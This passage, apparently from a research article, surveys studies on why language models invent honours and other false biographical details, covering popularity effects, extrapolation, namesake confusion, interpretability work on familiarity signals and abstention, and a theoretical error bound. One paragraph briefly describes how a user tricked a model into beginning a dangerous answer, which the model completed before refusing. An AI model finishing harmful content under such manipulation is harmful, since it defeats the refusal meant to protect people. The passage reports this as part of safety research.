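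Popularity seems to affect whether an error is related to the person. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the part of the computation that carries information from the name to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, the error depended on what the model associated with the name; if it changed them little, the error was a generic guess. "Chicago" would be an error of the first kind, because Obama has strong ties to the city but was born in Honolulu.

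| Popularity of subject | Correct | Error tied to the name | Generic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Total errors fell from 95% to 48% as popularity rose, but errors tied to the name rose from 1% to 14%. The invented honours in the self-audits look more like errors tied to the name, since inventing a poetry prize for a poetry blogger requires some information about the blogger. If that is right, invented honours could become more common as a person becomes better known, at least up to a point, even as total errors fall. But Cheang and colleagues didn't test honours separately, and their model is far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

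Popularity here means how well known the person in the question is, not how well known the wrong answer is. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous.

### Errors per answer and errors per question

"Error rate" can mean two things. *Errors per answer given* is the share of a model's answers that are false. *Errors per question asked* is the share of all questions that get a false answer, so abstentions don't count as errors. The second rate equals the first multiplied by the share of questions the model answers.

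The following numbers are made up to show how far the two can diverge:

| Person | Chance that the model answers | Errors per answer given | Errors per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Moderately known | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Famous | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The share of answers that are wrong falls steadily as people become better known. The share of questions that get a wrong answer is highest for moderately known people, because the model often answers questions about them and often gets them wrong. This share is low for unknown people because the model rarely answers, though it is almost always wrong when it does, and low for famous people because the model nearly always answers and is usually right.

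The gap appears in Boudourides's results, where the model supplied a birth date for 1,085 of the 1,527 philosophers he could match to its output. Of those dates, 795 were in neither database. That is 73% of the dates supplied but 52% of the matched philosophers.

Someone reading a biography needs to know the errors per answer to judge how far to trust it. Marchbanks would care more about errors per question, because that measures how often people who look her up read something false about her.

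A third measure is the number of errors per biography. Min and colleagues ran an automated version of their test on 500 more people and found that GPT-4 was about as accurate per claim as ChatGPT. But GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, so its biographies contained more false claims. GPT-4 also declined to answer for 12% of people, compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

### Is there really a hump in the middle?

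The published FActScore results are consistent with errors per question either rising steadily as people become more obscure or peaking among moderately known people. The scores leave out abstentions, and Min and colleagues don't report how many fell in each popularity band. ChatGPT declined to write biographies of 14% of the 183 people. If those people were spread evenly across the bands, errors per question would be by far the highest for the most obscure people. If they were all in the lowest band, ChatGPT would have declined roughly 70% of the biographies in that band. Only about 24% of the claims it might have made about people in that band would then have been unsupported, close to the 20% for the most famous people.

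For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote roughly 18,000 questions on films, books, academia and general topics, and told models to reply "unsure" if they weren't confident. They divided the subjects into three bands, each with a third of the total popularity, so the top band is very small. Among scholars, it contains about 2% of people, while the bottom band contains 82%. The table gives GPT-4's results, with errors per answer calculated from the published percentages.

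| Topic | Popularity | Correct | Wrong (errors per question) | Unsure or blank | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | High | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
| | Middle | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| | Low | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Films | High | 59% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| | Middle | 55% | 17% | 28% | 24% |
| | Low | 11% | 15% | 74% | 57% |
| Academia | High | 16% | 10% | 74% | 39% |
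| | Middle | 11% | 7% | 83% | 39% |
| | Low | 4% | 4% | 92% | 49% |

Across all topics, GPT-4's answers were least reliable for obscure subjects, but it gave fewer wrong answers about them because it declined so often. Errors per question rise as subjects become better known, which matches the first half of the predicted hump. The predicted fall among the most famous subjects hardly appears. Errors on films peak slightly in the middle, but with about 1,000 questions per band, a two-point difference could easily be chance. In the most popular tenth of the top band, GPT-4 was wrong 21% of the time, compared with 23% for the whole band. This fall fits the prediction but could also be chance.

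In academia, wrong answers rose all the way to the top band. One possible reason is that even the best-known 2% of scholars are not famous by general standards. Errors might peak among them and fall only at the level of Nobel laureates. On one academic question, about where the engineer Josef Kittler took his doctorate, GPT-4 answered Surrey, where he is a professor, instead of Cambridge. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it said Zuckerman had a Harvard degree.

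The error rate of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had no hump. It rose from 30% of questions in the top band to 33% in the middle and 39% at the bottom. The model replied "unsure" or left the answer blank slightly more than half the time in every band. A hump can appear only if a model abstains much more often about unknown people than about moderately known ones. Whether a model makes more errors about Marchbanks than about a complete unknown therefore depends on how its developers trained it to abstain.

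The hump remains a prediction, with partial support from GPT-4's results. GPT-4's errors per question ranged only from 16% to 23%, a much narrower range than the made-up figures of 5% and 32%. A request for a biography could produce a sharper hump than these questions did. Sun and colleagues invited the model to answer "unsure" and asked for one fact at a time, whereas a user who asks "Who is Ilse Marchbanks?" does neither. If the model has learned her field and employer, it is more likely to start writing, and it may then go on to her education and prizes.

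### Do newer models have the same slope?

Newer models have more information about obscure people, mainly because the largest models are now larger. Li tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In each tier, accuracy stayed low until models reached a certain size, then rose quickly and levelled off. This size was larger for more obscure tiers. Among 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by only about 0.13 percentage points for each month later a model was released, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

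This suggests that a larger model has information about more people, which moves the drop in accuracy to more obscure people without making it less steep. Mallen and colleagues saw little benefit from size on their least popular questions, perhaps because even GPT-3 was too small to store such obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that models would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, while the largest open model in Li's comparison has 1.6 trillion.

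Li's results measure how much models get right and don't show how often they make false statements. Wrong answers and refusals both get no credit, so a model that invents an employer scores the same as one that refuses to answer. Li and Shi's recognition scores for current models have the same limitation, but they also recorded how often models refused to answer about each name and published the responses. Other researchers could separate the false biographies from the vague ones, then use the data on hundreds of working academics to check whether the error rate peaks for those who are moderately well known.

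*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models, including GPT-5.2, matched medical terms to their codes in a standard catalogue. The models invented codes only slightly more often for rarer terms, with a correlation of −0.04. This result probably has little bearing on errors about people, because the test measured how common a condition was in hospital records, and a common condition can still have a code that rarely appears in the text models learn from.

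If error rates do peak for moderately known people, and the relationship between error rate and how well known someone is shifts as models improve, better models could temporarily make more errors about people who move from unknown to moderately known. The error rate for these people would fall again only once models had learned enough about their careers or had become better at leaving out details they lack information about.

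## How does a model arrive at an honour the person never received?

A model that has learned Marchbanks's field and employer, but nothing about her prizes, still has a lot of information about other historians. It can complete her biography with whatever usually appears in theirs. This is *extrapolation*, filling in an unknown fact about a person from facts that usually go with the known ones. Most invented honours probably arise this way, although nearly all the experiments on extrapolation concern other facts, such as birthplaces and universities. The main alternative is that the honour is real but belongs to a namesake.

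### From a career to a prize

Suppose the model has written that Marchbanks is a British historian and a lecturer at Hull. Those words make British institutions more likely to appear next than American ones, and history prizes more likely than poetry prizes. When the text reaches "She is a Fellow of the", the model gives the Royal Historical Society a high probability because many British historians belong to it. The fellowship then probably makes a research prize more likely in the next clause.

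In a hypothetical group of 100 professors with similar careers, 12 hold award A, 5 hold award B, 3 hold award C and 80 hold none. The best guess about any one of them is that they have won nothing, which would be right 80% of the time. But once a biography reads "her honours include", "none" is no longer a possible continuation, so the three awards share all the probability.

| Award | Share of professors | Probability after "her honours include" |
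|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 25% |
| C | 3% | 15% |
| None | 80% | 0% |

Each new figure is the old one divided by 20%, the total for the three awards, so award A rises from 12% to 60%. It is now the most likely way to finish the sentence, even though the professor probably doesn't have it and the model has no new information about her.

If the model wrote this sentence about all 100 professors and always chose award A, it would be right about 12 and wrong about 88. Eighty of the errors would be additions, and the other eight would be substitutions if the three awards count as one kind of honour.

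The model would invent honours even if it mentioned them much less often. Suppose 20% of professors have an honour and the model mentions one in 20% of biographies, but it has no information about which professors have one. Of every 20 biographies that mention an honour, 16 would describe someone who has none. Honours may also be more common in biographies than in real careers, because people probably write more about prizewinners. If the 20% with an honour each had five biographies online and everyone else had one, 56% of the biographies would mention an honour.

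This is a simplification, because a model has no list of professors to count, and even weak information linking a person's name to a prize would change the probabilities. Its training also affects whether it starts the sentence.

Early models often failed when the true answer was "none". In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021), Razniewski, Yates and colleagues gave GPT-3 unfinished sentences. No woman had landed on the Moon, but GPT-3 continued "the first woman on the moon was" with the names of real astronauts, including Sally Ride. Alan Turing never married, but GPT-3's top answer after "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington". Wikidata can record that a person has no spouse, whereas GPT-3 only continued text, so it had to continue the sentence somehow.

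They also prompted GPT-3 for awards that Turing had won. Its top-ranked answer was the Turing Award, which was named after him and did not exist until 12 years after his death. Lower-ranked answers included the Nobel Prize. GPT-3 could have extrapolated the Nobel from other famous scientists, but the Turing Award more likely came from the shared name. A model can therefore arrive at a false honour through a word association that has little to do with the careers of similar people.

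### Details added to people who don't exist

Fictional people are useful for studying extrapolation because a model can't have learned anything true about them. For *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had an early Llama model write short biographies of 100,000 fictional people, giving it six facts about each. For Nicole Kevin Pratt, these were her birthday, her home city (Baltimore), her field of study (management), her college (Haverford), her employer (Procter & Gamble), and the city where she worked (Cincinnati).

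A second paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (2023) reproduces some of the results. Llama described Pratt as a vice president of the company's Global Business Services and a former assistant brand manager. It described Hunter Bennett Kenny, a fictional politics graduate of Queens College in New York, as a former student council president who had interned for Senator Chuck Schumer and graduated *cum laude* (with honours). The supplied facts did not include any of these posts or the honour.

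These details suit the careers, as extrapolation predicts, but not always the dates. Kenny's birth year was 2033, so Schumer would have been over 100 when Kenny was at college. The biographies show what a model adds, but not how often a chatbot would add it when asked about a real person. Allen-Zhu and Li asked for prose about someone fictional, which gives a model more reason to make things up.

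Models seem to invent some kinds of fact more readily than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models with questions about fictitious people, companies, landmarks and other things. The questions covered 15 kinds of fact, including a person's university and profession but not their awards. The models should have declined to answer, so any specific answer counted as an invention.

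Their proposed explanation starts from the fact that a model represents names and answers as lists of numbers. For some kinds of fact, a single formula roughly converts one into the other:

predicted answer = W × name + b

W and b are numbers that stay the same for every name. If the formula works well for, say, landmarks and their countries, the model can produce a plausible country for any landmark, including one that doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues measured how much closer the formula brought the name to the true answer. The better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. These correlations are evidence of a link, but they don't prove that the models use such a formula when they invent an answer.

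It isn't clear how well the formula would work for honours, but the test helps explain why false honours look believable. Among 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects, 81% were plausible answers of the right type, such as a real but incorrect country. Several of the false honours in the self-audits, including the OBE and the MacArthur fellowship, were also real honours attributed to the wrong person.

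### When a guess is right

Extrapolation also produces many true statements. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) tested BERT, an early language model, on facts missing from Wikidata. BERT correctly gave Italian as the language of the film *Il mio paese*, which it could infer from the title. It did much worse on who had produced something, with 22% accuracy, because the clues were weaker. Honours are probably closer to the second case.

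A correct answer, such as that Marchbanks works at Hull, could therefore be a lucky guess and doesn't prove that a model has learned the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,209 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, completed correctly. Researchers had used these statements to study how models recall facts. But the model probably relied on clues such as a Swedish-sounding name for 510 of the answers, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised the fact.

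To separate these cases, Saynova and colleagues reworded each question several times. They called an answer confident if it was among the model's three most likely answers for at least five wordings. A confident answer about an invented person had to come from a clue, because there was no fact to recall. They also traced the computation inside the models and found that recall depended more on the middle layers and guesses more on the late ones.

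A clue can outweigh a fact even when the model has learned both. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measured the association between a fragment of text *s* and an answer *o* like this:

association = log( P(o given s) / P(o) )

The association between a fragment of text and an answer is positive if the fragment makes the answer more likely than usual. In a simplified account, the model gives a false answer when that answer's strongest association with any fragment is larger than the true answer's. Researchers gave OLMo-7B, a small open model, text about a successful singer born in New York whose name began with "El". The model often completed the name as Elton John, who is English, rather than Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* gave no reason to choose Elton John, but it made the model even more likely to name him because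 he wrote songs for the film.

The same competition could give Marchbanks the wrong doctorate, because thousands of pages connect British historians with Cambridge and very few connect her with Leeds. Her invented prize is harder to explain this way, because she has no real prize for it to compete with.

### The experiment on 20,000 synthetic people

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by controlling how strongly one fact about a person predicted another. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of them. The texts contained no errors, so the models could not have copied a false answer from them.

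Wang and colleagues used surnames as the clue, linking them to particular attribute values, much as surnames ending in "kov" often go with Russian birthplaces. Each person received the value linked to their surname with probability ρ (rho), and otherwise a random value from the full list, so a higher ρ meant a stronger link. At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the value. If ρ were 0.9 and there were 100 possible cities, about 90% of people with a given surname would come from the same city.

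The team then asked the models about people who weren't in the training texts. As ρ rose, the models became more likely to answer with the value linked to the surname. They had learned a real pattern and applied it to people they had no information about.

These errors were also hard to catch. Wang and colleagues tested several *detectors*, methods for flagging answers that are probably false. Some use low or widely spread token probabilities as the signal, and one uses patterns in the model's internal activity. The team invented people by changing the middle names of known ones, then checked whether the detectors could separate answers about the two groups. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most performed poorly by ρ = 0.9. Many detectors flag answers when the model is uncertain, and a strong pattern makes it less uncertain. The result was similar for SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion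 parameters, after further training on the synthetic people.

Training the models to abstain also worked less well as ρ rose. The team added examples in which the correct reply to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". At high values of ρ, the models had more trouble telling unknown people from those they had learned about. They abstained less often on questions about other unknown people. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had learned about, mostly because they abstained when they shouldn't have.

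Larger models were no better at this, at least between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. The result may not hold for today's main chatbots, which are far larger. The team also found that training a model to abstain on one attribute had almost no effect on the others. If this also holds for large models, training one to abstain on birthdays would do little to stop it inventing prizes.

A mathematical argument in the paper explains why confidence is a poor guide. If every question has the answer +1 or −1, and a pattern in one region makes +1 correct 99% of the time, the average answer there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In another region, the answers are random and average zero. A predictor that learns the pattern will give a value near 0.98 for any new question in the first region. A detector that rejects values close to zero will catch guesses in the random region but miss errors in the patterned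 one. Wang and colleagues proved this, under certain assumptions, for a simple type of predictor that has memorised all its training examples and still generalises well. If the predictor ignored the pattern, its guesses would be easier to detect, but it would be almost useless on new questions.

### Does this happen in GPT-5?

Nobody outside the companies can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a proxy. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions, ten times each. For every question, they took the most common answer and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both that answer and the people and things in the question, then divided by the number that mention either.

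When this overlap was higher, the models gave their answers higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more often. In the two smaller models, detectors performed worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap.

The detector result is stronger evidence than the confidence result, because the confidence figures appear to include correct answers. Things that truly belong together also share Wikipedia articles, so correct answers should have high overlap too, and this could explain some of the rise. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the team had only the confidence and consistency measures.

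None of the controlled experiments involved honours. The clue was a surname rather than a career, and every synthetic person had a true value for all six attributes. The models could therefore substitute a wrong value, such as the wrong university, but could not give a prize to someone who had none. Honours are also less predictable than the experiments' attributes were at high ρ. In the worked example, only 12% of the professors hold award A, but the probability of award A rises to 60% after "her honours include", so a detector that examines the text at that point might find little sign of uncertainty.

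The paper's appendix includes one example about a real honour. The model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In Wikipedia, the phrase "computer scientist" overlapped with the Association about eight times as much as with the Academy, while Adve's own name had very little overlap with either. The model substituted one organisation for another, apparently by extrapolating from her profession, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

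### Do models learn about groups before individuals?

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a small model throughout its training on synthetic biographies. The model quickly learned how common each value was, such as what share of people had attended each university. Its performance then plateaued at about the best level possible using those overall shares but no information about any individual. Only after this plateau did it learn which university went with which person. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about.

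The team also examined *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier word affects the next one. In the early phase, the model gave little weight to the person's name and more to the words that indicated the kind of fact, such as "received their education in". Attention to the name developed during the plateau.

Some runs resembled the real world, where people write far more about some individuals than others. In one, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared more often than the rest. By the end of training, the model was accurate on this group but only about 50% accurate on everyone else. Moderately known people are probably like the second group, in that a model has learned the patterns of their profession well but only some of the facts about them.

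Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. During the plateau, its predictions for them reflected how common each answer was overall, so it was suitably uncertain. It began to make confident false predictions at about the time it started learning facts about individuals. The team suggests that the two may go together in current models.

A model that only extrapolated would give the three awards in the worked example 60%, 25% and 15%. The model in this experiment did worse than that on unfamiliar people because it put too much probability on particular wrong values. This may happen because an unfamiliar name partly matches the names of people in the training text and brings up facts about them. Zucchet and colleagues ask which people influence these answers but leave the question to future work. If similar names do have this effect, extrapolation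 and namesake confusion may be harder to separate than they seem.

The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned, so its false answers were partly detectable. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that some detectors worked well at ρ = 0. The Zucchet experiment corresponds to that case because its names didn't predict any attributes.

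Later training can strengthen the effect of the sentence's form. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, they used only B and C as the target answers. When they later asked other unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the correct answer was. By the same logic, a chatbot trained on detailed example biographies of people it has barely encountered may learn to give similar details about any obscure person. Those details could include prizes, although Kang and colleagues didn't test honours separately.

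A model may invent an honour because training on unfamiliar people has made it pay less attention to names. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions about synthetic people, including some it had never encountered. When every training question about one attribute concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. It also paid less attention to the person's name, so the surrounding words had more influence. Adding a small amount of familiar material at the end of training largely reversed the damage. In Marchbanks's case, this kind of shift would make the model rely more on the phrase "her honours include" and less on her name.

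### Honours that belong to a namesake

Namesake confusion needs no guess about what usually happens to historians, because a real person did win the honour.

Chiang and Lee devised D-FActScore to catch errors that ordinary FActScore misses, such as John Hemming's physics degree. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks every claim against that page alone. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the text is true only of a namesake. Annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

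| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 chat (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |

Llama's texts nearly always read as a single biography but combined details about 1.7 people on average. One gave the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley (1936) and the death year of an American football coach with the same name (1970). ChatGPT more often wrote a separate biography for each namesake.

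These gaps cover all kinds of claims, and every name in the test belonged to several people, so the gaps aren't rates for honours or for typical names. The models were also given Wikipedia passages to write from. Confusion could be worse when a model writes from memory, because it has no page titles to distinguish the people.

A bare name may not be enough to identify someone, however good the model is. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked five recent models whether records from the Mongol period referred to the same person. In five cases, different people had identical names, and every model got all five wrong when given only the names. With evidence from the sources, such as dates and family ties, the models made no false matches, though one abstained once. A user who asks "Who is John Hemming?" gives the model only a name. Adding the person's field or employer should help for the same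 reason, although the test didn't involve biographies.

Chiang and Lee found little sign that models confuse an obscure person with their most famous namesake. When a text covered only one of several possible people, it was the one with the most page views in 45% to 55% of cases. But the models had passages about each person to work from. A model writing from memory is probably more likely to confuse a lecturer with a well-known scientist of the same name, because it has learned more about the scientist.

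### Telling the explanations apart

The same false honour can arise in more than one way. If a chatbot says that Marchbanks won the Leverhulme Prize, it may have extrapolated from other historians or confused her with a prizewinner called Marchbanks. Several checks could distinguish the two explanations, but none of these studies ran them on honours.

| Check | Extrapolation predicts | Namesake confusion predicts |
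|---|---|---|
| Look for a namesake who holds the honour | There may be none | There is one |
| Change the name but keep the field and employer | The honour often stays | The honour usually disappears |
| Keep the name but change the field | The honour changes to suit the field | The honour often stays |
| Compare the other false facts in the biography | They are common among similar people | Several fit one other person |

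The first and easiest check is whether the person has a namesake. Monperrus has no known namesake, which suggests that the three models that credited him with a European Research Council grant extrapolated it.

The false degrees that ChatGPT gave Zuckerman, from universities where he had taught, don't fit either explanation well. When a sentence calls for a university that awarded him a degree, a strong link between his name and Harvard could be enough for the model to name Harvard.

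The American writer whom ChatGPT described as a British lexicographer with an OBE is harder to classify. The false details may all belong to a real British lexicographer with the same name. Or ChatGPT may have got his nationality wrong early on and then generated details typical of a British lexicographer. Finding a namesake with the degrees and jobs in ChatGPT's biography would strongly favour the first explanation.

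## Why does the model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A model that can guess a prize for Marchbanks could instead describe only her books and her post, or reply that it has no information about her honours. Chat models often say they don't know when a user asks about an unfamiliar name. Researchers who traced the computation inside models found a signal that turns this response off when a name is familiar, even if the model lacks the fact the user wants. Others argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions about sports, films, research papers and general knowledge, so applying it to honours is an inference.

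### Abstaining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, the model continued with "pickleball", although Batkin is a made-up person. Pretraining encourages this because the name of a sport usually follows those words in ordinary text. When asked the same thing as a chat question, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

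To explain the difference, the team looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept a person can name, such as Texas or basketball. They traced how these features affected one another. In a chat, the format alone activates a group of features that the team labelled "can't answer", which push the model towards an apology. An unfamiliar name strengthens this effect. When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

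The team checked this account by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned them down in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to this account, turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain on the Jordan question. The team also had to push features far beyond their usual levels to get clear effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

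They then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

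Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, explains that the signal can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Karpathy's case differs slightly because the model evidently linked him to deep learning and picked a paper to match. This makes it more relevant to Marchbanks, whose field the model may also have learned without learning her prizes. The signal seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, which doesn't guarantee that the model has any particular fact about the person.

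The case involves an invented paper, so it is not direct evidence about invented honours. Karpathy is also far better known than Marchbanks. Her name might activate the signal weakly, as Karpathy's did. It might also not activate the signal at all, as with Batson's name, and the model would then abstain.

A model has fewer chances to abstain when writing a biography than when answering a single question. In the Batkin case, the team traced the first word of the apology, where the model starts either to abstain or to answer. The prizes in a biography come several sentences later, and the tracing doesn't show whether anything switches abstention back on there. Anthropic found a related problem when a user tricked the model into starting a dangerous answer. Features that favour grammar and consistency pushed the model to finish its sentence, and it refused only when it began the next one. The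 same pressure could lead a model that has written "She received the" to name a prize, though Anthropic didn't test biographies.

All this comes from a few examples in one model, now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They describe the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to show how common they are.

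### The same signal in small open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and later reproduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as when a player was born. They classed each one as *known* if the model got at least two facts right and *unknown* if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

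The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler components. Each component corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers that makes up the state. They scored each component like this:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A component with a score near 1 is active for almost all known names and almost no unknown ones. The team reversed the subtraction to find components for unknown names. The best components worked for players, films, cities and songs. One of the "unknown" components responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", all slightly altered versions of familiar names.

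To test whether these directions affect abstention, the team added them to the model's internal state as it processed a question:

new state = old state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. The test consisted of asking the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown people and things. Without any change, the model abstained on some of them. Adding the "unknown" direction made it abstain on nearly all of them, while adding the "known" direction made it abstain on slightly fewer than usual. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced abstention. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. They also required an α large enough to make the added direction about twice the size of the state itself.

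The team found these directions in the pretrained version of Gemma, before any chat training, but the same directions controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. Chat training therefore seems to have linked declining to answer to an existing signal of familiarity. This would explain why the signal is a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact, since it developed before the model was trained to admit ignorance.

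Turning up the "unknown" direction also made the parts of the model that retrieve facts attend less to the name, and turning up the "known" direction had the opposite effect. A model that answers despite an unfamiliar name would then rely mostly on the rest of the sentence. This may help explain why Cheang and colleagues found that errors about obscure subjects were mostly generic.

### People between known and unknown

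Ferrando and colleagues classed people and things as known if the model got two facts right and unknown if it got none right, and discarded those with exactly one correct fact. Many moderately known people would be in the discarded group. If a model got Marchbanks's employer right and everything else wrong, she would be discarded. If it also got her field right, she would count as known, even though the model had no information about her doctorate or prizes. The experiment therefore shows how the signal behaves at the two extremes but not in between.

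The Karpathy example suggests that the signal comes in degrees and that a weak one can be enough to make the model answer. If this is common, models would start answering questions about people before learning much about them, as the predicted hump in errors requires. One example can't show that it is common. A direct test would measure the signal for each of the working academics in Li and Shi's study, then compare it with how often the model invents facts about them.

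Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error inside a model when it did answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier small model, they found a component that tended to be more active before wrong answers. When one wrong answer was compared with one right answer, the component was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the model's internal state contained some warning of an error, but the model answered anyway. This result covers only films, cities and songs, because the model abstained on almost every question about basketball players.

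Asking the model directly is a weaker check. The team asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and it leaned towards "yes" even for ones it did not know. So a user who asks a chatbot whether it is sure about Marchbanks's prize may learn little from the reply.

### Facts that appear only once

In the same 2025 paper that reports DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Kalai, he and his colleagues also asked three models for the title of his dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. GPT-4o correctly placed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but DeepSeek-R1 placed it at Harvard and Llama 4 Scout at MIT. The question had not asked for a university, so these two models added a wrong detail without being asked for it.

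The paper offers a mathematical explanation of why a pretrained model makes such errors even if its training text contains none. The argument uses the *singleton rate*, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Einstein's birthday appears many times in newspapers and encyclopedias, but someone else's may appear only in a single obituary. The singleton rate can be used to estimate how much is missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

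For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

errors per question asked ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *k* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives and how often things are true. Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear once, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and the model has seen a billion examples. The bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005 − δ, or about 19% if the model is well calibrated.

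A model could avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be badly calibrated, because people who mention a birthday in writing usually give the date. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text, which pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, so the model still makes errors. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models. Later training can make a model's answers differ from the text, and Kalai and colleagues stress that a system could avoid hallucination completely by answering a fixed list of questions and abstaining on everything else.

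The bound fits honours less well than birthdays. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but a British historian is much more likely to have a doctorate from Cambridge than from most other universities. It is also of little use for additions, because the training text rarely mentions even once that a person did not win a prize.

Honours may also appear too often for the singleton rate to explain the errors. A prize usually appears in an announcement, on the winner's CV and in event programmes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss the same puzzle for academic publications in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in Nature. Authors publicise their work in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The team suggests that a neural network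 may store titles less reliably than a database does. This could also explain why models attribute real prizes to the wrong person.

*Innovation* (2026) identifies another limit, this one in the 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala on which this work builds. The theory counts anything the source of the training text could contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, correctly naming a prize that Wikipedia omits would count as a hallucination, while repeating a false one that Wikipedia lists would not. The newer papers separate true statements from errors but still assume error-free training text. According to these papers, real error rates should be higher because models also copy falsehoods such as Germain's hot dog contest.

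### Why tests reward a guess

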